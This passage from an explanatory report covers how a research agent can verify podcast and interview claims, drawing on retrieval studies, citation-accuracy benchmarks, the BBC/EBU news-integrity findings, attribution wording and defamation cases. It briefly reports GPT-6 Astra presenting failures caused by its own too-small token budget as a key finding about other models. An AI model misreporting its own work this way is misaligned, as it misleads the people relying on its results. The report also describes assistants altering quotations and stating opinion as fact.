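Accuracy is misleading here because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. A program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5 percent of the time, more often than nearly every method in the table. Its macro-F1 would be only about 44, so macro-F1 is the better measure. The majority vote did hardly any better than this program.

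For Llama and Mistral, describing the source raised the macro-F1 of direct answers by about 2 points, while adding credibility to the ranking lowered it by 2.5 to 3.4 points. Removing weak sources made almost no difference. Qwen2's macro-F1 of 46.0 for direct answers may be a misprint, because removing weak sources apparently raised it to 69.9 without changing accuracy. The paper's text reports a 10-point gain for Llama from source information, but its results on these 611 claims show a gain of at most about 3 points over direct answers.

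Ge and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ranking method did worse. A credible source, like the national guide in the bus example, may not contain the relevant evidence, and reducing a description of a source to a number loses information. They also warn that removing weak sources can remove useful counter-evidence.

Ranking worked much better in a July 2026 study, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), which multiplied each document's relevance by a weight for its type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.5 for blogs and 0.3 for AI-generated text. Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The test used only ten queries on a collection of 120 health documents, so this was an increase from 24 to 36 relevant results out of 50. The researchers did no significance test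 and describe the results as exploratory.

The researchers had planted ten documents with false medical claims in the collection. Across ten queries, the planted documents' share of the top five results fell only from 0.32 (16 of 50) to 0.28 (14 of 50), and it rose for two of the queries.

Liu and colleagues ran a small side experiment on whether assessing source credibility improves accuracy. They gave models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, along with ten Google results. When they told gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, where the documents conflicted and asked it to answer again, its accuracy rose from 82.6 to 85.0 percent. When they also had a model assess how trustworthy each document was, accuracy rose from 85.03 to 85.19 percent, which is about one more correct answer on a test of about 800 questions.

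These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon counted relevant documents in the search results and did not test whether a model's answers improved. They also defined relevance by topic, not source type, so it isn't obvious why trusting journals more should raise that count. Perhaps most of the relevant documents in this small collection came from highly weighted source types. The other two studies scored final answers, which change only if the model would otherwise have believed the wrong document.

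The unreliable documents also differed. In the reranking study, the planted documents carried labels such as "AI-generated", which the system could use to mark them down. Real web pages have no such labels, and Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover every site. On TruthfulQA, documents that look authoritative may repeat the misconception. One model first said, correctly, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said that chewing was illegal, so trusting authoritative sources more would not have helped.

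Credibility information should therefore help most when strong sources cover the claim and the weak ones are wrong. Many podcast claims are too local or specialised for strong sources to cover. The limited evidence from CONFACT suggests that the agent should describe the source to the model, not use credibility to rank pages, and remove only pages that are clearly worthless as evidence.

### Searches that go wrong with speech

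A search for something a podcast guest said often finds the podcast itself. The episode notes, transcripts and articles quoting the guest will usually match the claim's wording better than an official report. An article that repeats the consultant's remark that ridership doubled looks like independent support, and models already tend to favour repeated text.

An agent should not count the show's own pages as evidence, though it can follow their links to studies. It should treat every page that credits the episode as part of the same source as the episode. LiveFC removes near-duplicate pages, but that step would probably miss an article that retells the consultant's story in new words.

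A speaker's figure may also be newer than any published document. Suppose the consultant says in February 2026 that ridership reached 18 million last year, and the latest annual report gives 16.4 million for 2024. The figures refer to different years, so they don't conflict, though a model could easily call this a contradiction. The right verdict is "not enough evidence" until the agency publishes its 2025 report. Before searching, the agent should use the recording date to convert "last year" to 2025. Chun and colleagues list time expressions like "last week" among the difficulties for systems built for text.

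Sometimes the document and the speaker use different definitions. US transit agencies report "unlinked passenger trips", which count every boarding, so a commuter who changes buses once counts as two trips. A city that redesigns its routes so that more people have to change buses can report higher ridership without carrying anyone new. If the consultant meant that twice as many people ride the bus, the agency's table can't confirm that claim.

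### When silence counts against a claim

If the search finds nothing, the agent has to decide whether that is evidence against the claim. It can use the same odds calculation as for a speaker's word, with the failed search as the evidence.

Suppose the consultant says that the manufacturer recalled the city's new buses last spring. The US road safety regulator publishes vehicle recalls in a searchable database. If the recall happened, the agent might have a 5 percent chance of missing it. If it didn't happen, the agent would find nothing about 98 percent of the time, allowing for an occasional mix-up with another recall. So if the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.05, and a claim that started at a probability of 0.5 falls to about 0.05.

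Now suppose the consultant says that drivers used to let their friends ride free. Documents would rarely mention this, so the agent would find nothing perhaps 97 percent of the time if the claim were true and 99 percent if it were false. The ratio of these is 0.98, so finding nothing leaves the probability that the claim is true at about 0.5.

The lack of a record counts against a spoken claim when someone would almost certainly have recorded the event, the record would be public, and the agent would have found it. The agent can test its search by looking for something similar that it knows exists. To check a claim about a bus recall, for example, it can look for an earlier recall of the same make of bus. If it can't find that either, its failure to find a record is only weak evidence against the claim. Repeating the search with slightly different words adds little, because the attempts may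 all fail for the same reason.

If a guest says a bridge collapsed in a large city last month and no news outlet mentions it, the claim is almost certainly false. A lack of coverage is much weaker evidence against a claim about something that happened an hour ago, or in a town with no local newspaper.

When a search doesn't find a source that a speaker mentioned, the agent has to work out which claim that result counts against. If a guest says "There's a Harvard study showing that free buses reduce car traffic" and the agent finds no such study, the guest may have named the wrong university. The failed search is some evidence against the citation, but much weaker evidence against the claim about traffic.

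### How accurately research agents cite and check

Recent agents usually cite real and relevant pages, but those pages often don't support what the agents wrote. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. Software extracted each cited claim and fetched the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

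For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant. But the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported if the page didn't mention it, so unsupported claims aren't necessarily false.

Some of the failures may come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The researchers also shortened pages to 5,000 characters for the relevance test. If they did the same for the support test, the judge could have missed evidence further down the page.

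The researchers then limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. These are the shares of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up what each one said. That is plausible, but reports based on more research may also contain more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The results for two calls probably rest on very few claims, since 11 out of 14 would give 78.6 percent. On a smaller scale, Ge and colleagues similarly found that giving models ten passages instead of five did not improve their answers. An agent can search widely and still check each sentence of its draft against one freshly opened page at a time.

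Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. The tasks, models and scoring rules differ, so these figures don't show whether agents are getting better or worse.

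When several agents work together, any of them can introduce a mistake, such as by misreading a page or changing the meaning of notes while rewriting them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for tracing faulty sentences to the responsible agent and applies it to three open-source research systems. A developer could use this method to decide where an extra check would help most.

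Epoch AI has tested more recent models on its own work, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. The tests show how models handle whole research tasks, but they don't measure citation accuracy. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a round with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its staff.

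*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The models may still meet that standard on some of Epoch AI's work. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

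In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A research agent makes the same kind of mistake if its search fails for technical reasons and it reports that no evidence exists.

An agent should also have a different model, or a person, check whether the cited passages support its draft, because AI judges can favour their own output. Onweller and colleagues list this bias among the limits of their method.

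## What to assert, what to attribute and what to leave out

After checking a spoken claim, an agent can state it as fact, attribute it to the speaker, or leave it out. The choice depends on how likely the claim seems and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How sure an agent has to be

Suppose that a correct statement is worth b to the reader, a wrong one costs c, and leaving the claim out is worth nothing either way. If the claim is true with probability p, stating it as fact has an expected value of

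p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive only when p is greater than c / (b + c). If a wrong figure does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent needs to be more than 90 percent sure. If the harm and the good are equal, anything over 50 percent is enough.

The agent should decide separately for each claim how sure it must be before asserting it. A wrong ridership figure in a blog post about buses is a nuisance, while a wrong drug dose could kill someone. If the harm of wrongly calling someone a thief is 99 times the benefit of rightly doing so, the agent has to be 99 percent sure. The user is often better placed than the agent to judge these ratios.

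The threshold also determines how strong the evidence from a speaker has to be. A threshold of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The story about the scrapped warehouse robots started at odds of 0.25 to 1, so the agent would need a likelihood ratio of 36 before stating it as fact. The consultant's remark had a ratio of 3, and would have had 12 on a fact-checked show. An agent should hardly ever state such an unlikely claim as fact when one guest is the only source.

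An attributed version may also be useful to the reader. If its value is *a* whether or not the claim is true, stating the claim as fact is better only when *p* exceeds (*a* + *c*) / (*b* + *c*). With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.93.

Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that language models guess too readily because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In such a test c is 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They proposed telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a target of 0.9 the deduction is nine points, the same nine-to-one ratio as before.

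The formula doesn't help an agent that misjudges its own probabilities. If c is nine times b and the agent is right about only 70 percent of the claims it feels 95 percent sure of, stating one of those claims loses 2b on average (0.7b − 2.7b).

### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose a news article says that 15 percent of a hospital's nurses left last year, and the agent is 80 percent sure the figure is correct. With b at 1 and c at 9, stating it now would have an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the agent would do better to leave it out. But it could first check the hospital's own staffing table. Since the agent might misread the table, suppose this check would confirm a correct figure 95 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent of the time.

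| | Figure is right | Figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Table seems to confirm it | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Table doesn't seem to confirm it | 0.04 | 0.19 |

If the table seems to confirm the figure, the probability that the figure is right rises to 0.76 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.99, and the agent can state it. Otherwise the probability falls to 0.17 and the agent leaves it out. The expected value with the check is 0.76 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.67, compared with 0 for leaving the figure out without checking. The check is therefore worth making if the effort counts for less than about two thirds of the value of a correct statement.

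A check is useful only if some result would change what the agent writes. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.998 would still be at 0.96 after a failed look-up, so it would state the figure anyway. One that starts at 0.3 would reach only 0.89 after a successful look-up, so it would need a second, independent check before stating the figure. The stakes matter too, because with c at 99, even the 0.987 from the successful look-up in the table would fall just short of the threshold.

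### The choices in order

In the earlier example, the hospital's director of nursing said in an interview, "Fifty percent of our nurses left last year." What the agent writes about nurse turnover depends on what it finds.

1. State the fact and cite the primary source: "Fifteen percent of the hospital's nurses left in 2025, according to its staffing table."
2. Attribute the claim and report what the check found: "The director of nursing said in March 2026 that half the hospital's nurses had left the year before, but its staffing table gives 15 percent."
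3. Attribute the claim and say that it could not be confirmed: "The director of nursing said in March 2026 that half the hospital's nurses had left the year before. This could not be confirmed, because the hospital publishes no turnover figures and the state's nursing survey doesn't cover single hospitals."
4. Leave the claim out.

A reader who only wants to know about turnover needs the table, not the interview that led the agent to it. The director's statement belongs in the report if readers may have already heard it or if the disagreement matters to them. In that case, the correction should go in the same sentence, because a search tool that splits the report into passages could otherwise return the claim without it. The note at the end of NPR's Jim Banks interview has this problem.

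The BBC's editorial guidelines say that its staff should normally attribute claims they can't corroborate. That is a sensible minimum, but an agent could follow this rule and still fill a report with unconfirmed remarks. A better test is whether the reader would want to know about the claim despite the doubt. A patients' group investigating this hospital probably would, but someone reading about nurse turnover nationally would lose nothing if the agent left the claim out.

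An agent that includes a claim it could not confirm should say where it looked, so that the reader can judge how much the lack of confirmation matters.

Leaving things out can also mislead readers. If an agent drops every unconfirmed complaint about a hospital but keeps the hospital's own figures, its report will favour the hospital even though every sentence is true.

### Why "X said" is not enough

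Even if the sentence "The director said that half the nurses had left" is accurate, a reader who asked about turnover will take "half" as the answer, because people assume a report includes a figure for a reason.

Readers also forget where they heard things. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles credited to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared. Later researchers could reproduce this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, so it may not apply to every attributed claim. Other writers can drop an attribution much faster than readers forget it. John Hennessy's remark about the cost of an AI query soon became a statistic about electricity that newspapers credited to research institutes.

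Sometimes the fact that someone said something is itself news. A chief executive's promise not to cut jobs matters to the staff whether or not the executive means it, and a minister's threat of tariffs can move markets within minutes. To identify these cases, an agent can ask whether it would still report the statement if it knew the statement was false. It would report Banks's accusation, because a congressman made it during an impeachment inquiry. It would normally drop the director's "fifty percent", unless the director had used the figure to ask a legislature for money. When an agent reports a statement for this reason, it should still include the result of the check.

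### How AI assistants handle other people's statements

The most detailed evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers.

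| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Inaccurate direct quotations (of the 1,053 answers with any) | 12% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Gemini had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three. Most of the gap came from sourcing. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different site or gave no link.

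Presenting opinion as fact was one of the rarer faults, but it is the one most likely to affect an agent that reads interviews. Answering a question from Czech Radio, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. Attributing the claims to Vondra and the White House would have fixed both errors.

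Perplexity made a different mistake with a Georgian broadcaster's website. It found nothing there about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that the broadcaster had said he did not. An agent that writes "could not be confirmed" should check that later drafts don't turn this into a denial.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra ones broadcasters had added. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini couldn't give a plain "we don't know" and offered an explanation instead. In terms of the threshold, the assistants behaved as if c were close to zero.

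The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Each broadcaster graded answers about its own journalism. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 percent across broadcasters, perhaps partly because some graders were stricter. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may also have caused some of the sourcing faults, as the researchers suggest for Gemini.

The tested assistants are also out of date. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were already improving, since the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own tests had fallen from 51 to 37 percent in about six months. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), from July, still relied on the 2025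 results.

### Choosing the words

The verb of attribution can tell readers whether to believe a claim.

| Verb | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Said | Nothing about whether the claim is true |
| Revealed, pointed out, explained | The claim is true |
| Admitted | The claim is true and embarrassing |
| Confirmed | The claim is true and the speaker was in a position to know |
| Claimed, insisted | The writer has doubts |
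| Alleged | Nobody has proved it, and it usually involves wrongdoing |

An agent that writes "The director revealed that half the nurses had left" is asserting that half the nurses left. "The director claimed" suggests that the director may be wrong or lying, which is unfair if the agent hasn't checked. Newsroom style guides such as Reuters' generally prefer "said" for this reason. "Thinks" and "believes" are risky too, because a recording shows only what someone said.

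Readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. The Associated Press tells its reporters never to alter a quotation, even to correct minor grammatical errors. This rule is stricter than the magazine practice of fixing small slips, but it suits an agent better because software may already have tidied the transcript. If the exact words are clumsy, the agent can paraphrase them without quotation marks.

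In one example found by the EBU and BBC, Perplexity presented a paraphrase as a quotation. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the union leader Sharon Graham said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity's version, in quotation marks, used the phrases "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation". The quotation was false because Graham did not use those words. They would have been passable as a paraphrase, although compensation is only one kind of mitigation.

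An exact quotation is most useful when the wording is disputed, ambiguous or itself the news. It is also safer when a paraphrase could change the point. For example, ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source had suggested he lacked "preparation", a difference the Spanish broadcaster RTVE called a very relevant nuance.

An attribution should name the speaker, not just the programme. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. An agent that writes "according to the podcast" makes the same mistake. The attribution should also give the role the speaker held at the time, if that role explains how they would know.

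The agent should give the recording date if it can find it, because an episode may come out weeks later. The timestamp helps readers find the remark quickly, but it fits better in the citation than in the sentence, for example "director of nursing, interview recorded 12 March 2026, at 14:05".

### Keeping the qualifications

A summary can change a statement's meaning by dropping a qualification. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The correct share is 86 percent of the events studied, but a reader of ChatGPT's answer would have calculated 11 percent.

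After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, several assistants mentioned an early US Geological Survey estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 people might have died. RTVE's journalists noted that the agency's model gave that range a 35 percent probability. Without the percentage, a reader would take the range as the agency's best guess, although the model put the chance of a toll outside it at 65 percent.

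In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how often ten language models overgeneralised when summarising scientific papers, typically by turning "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Researchers state the limits of their claims more clearly in papers than guests do on podcasts, so summaries of speech could easily lose more of those limits, although the study didn't test that.

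Agents are especially likely to lose a speaker's hedges because they rewrite each claim several times, typically while extracting, note-taking, drafting and editing. If each of these four rewrites had a 90% chance of keeping a hedge, the final report would include it only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The agent should therefore check its final sentence against the speaker's exact words rather than its own notes.

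Each hedge has to stay with the part of the claim it qualifies. A fair version of the restaurant owner's claim is "The owner said about half of restaurants close within five years, and thought the figure came from a government table." An agent shouldn't add its own hedges to a speaker's claim. If it has doubts, it should state them as its own findings.

When a speaker seems to have misstated a figure, the agent should give both the spoken figure and the one probably intended. If the audio and the director's other statements point to a slip, the agent can write: "The director said 'fifty percent', apparently meaning 15 percent, the figure on a slide the director showed the board that month." The word "apparently" marks the agent's inference, and readers can check it against the slide. Printing "fifty percent" alone would hold the director to a number they probably didn't mean. If the slip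 itself doesn't matter, the agent can leave out the interview and cite the table.

### Invented quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth. Within a week, the New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. Its report, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds of error.

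- The technology journalist Kara Swisher told the newspaper that she "never said" a remark about AI that the book credited to her.
- The book credited two quotations to a work by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She said that they weren't in it and were also wrong.
- A real remark by Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, came from a 2023 radio interview, but the book credited it to one of her own books.
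- A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was partly real and partly invented. He thought that the invented part would have been acceptable "without the quotation marks".

Broussard's case is the easiest for an agent to repeat. The words were authentic, so a search would have seemed to confirm them, but a reader would not have found them in the book.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, later wrote that 26 quotations had failed scrutiny. *The Future of Truth* had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He writes that editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly, and that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. He had used ChatGPT and Claude, and he accepts responsibility for the errors.

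Rosenbaum says that AI altered genuine quotations. He has an interest in saying so, because it makes the errors look less careless than if he had copied unchecked quotations from a chatbot. His account is plausible, because language models do smooth out wording when asked to edit. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, advertises a November podcast in which Rosenbaum "explains how AI fooled him". Using "explains" instead of "says" presents his account as established.

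In the same essay, Rosenbaum asks ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and prints the reply as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A chatbot's output is not a company statement, and an agent reporting OpenAI's position should cite a document that OpenAI published.

An agent can prevent most of these errors by having a program compare every quotation in the draft with the exact words and source in its claim record. The program has to run after the last edit, because an edit can change a quotation that was correct.

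### Repeating an accusation

Accusations need more care than figures because a false one can ruin someone and lead to a defamation claim. Under the long-standing repetition rule in English law, it is no defence to say that you were only repeating what someone else had said. Suppose a podcast guest says that a former business partner stole from the company, and a report carefully attributes the claim to the guest. A publisher who relies on the defence of truth still has to prove the theft, not just that the guest alleged it. US law also generally treats someone who repeats a libel as if they had made the statement themselves, but a public figure who sues there has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

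Courts don't apply the rule mechanically. *Brown v Bower* (Foubister, 2017) explains that a report means a person is guilty only if its overall effect is to adopt or endorse the allegation. A report that doesn't go that far may still suggest grounds for suspicion, which can also be defamatory. English law gives some protection to "reportage", meaning neutral coverage of each side's allegations in a dispute, and both countries protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. An agent with a good reason to mention an accusation should therefore prefer the court record to the podcast, include any denial, and avoid verbs like "revealed".

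Recent cases over AI output mostly concern accusations that the software allegedly made up. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives three grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

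Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, he had seen several warnings about errors and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Tedone thinks a similar defamation claim could also fail in England, where a claimant must show serious harm, but that the argument from warnings may weaken as people come to trust AI more.

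A Munich court took a much stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* dates the decision to 28 May 2026. Someone had searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, and the overview described the publisher as known for disreputable practices. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it cited contained some of the connections it drew.

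Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the court rejected both points because the overview was a self-contained statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. The publishers had also complained to Google on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

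On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which alleges that the company's Bard chatbot made false accusations about him. The ruling doesn't decide whether Google is liable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Starbuck also accuses Google of deliberately building bias against him into the model, and that he bases this accusation on the chatbot's own output. The judge declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. A research agent should give such output very little weight, since chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly.

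The harm can be commercial as well as personal. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) describes how customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, although the state had never sued it.

None of these cases tests what happens when an agent accurately reports a named podcast guest's accusation. For now, the older rule about repetition is the best guide, and neither a disclaimer nor a link is a dependable defence. When the accusation concerns a private person and no public record supports it, the agent should normally leave it out.
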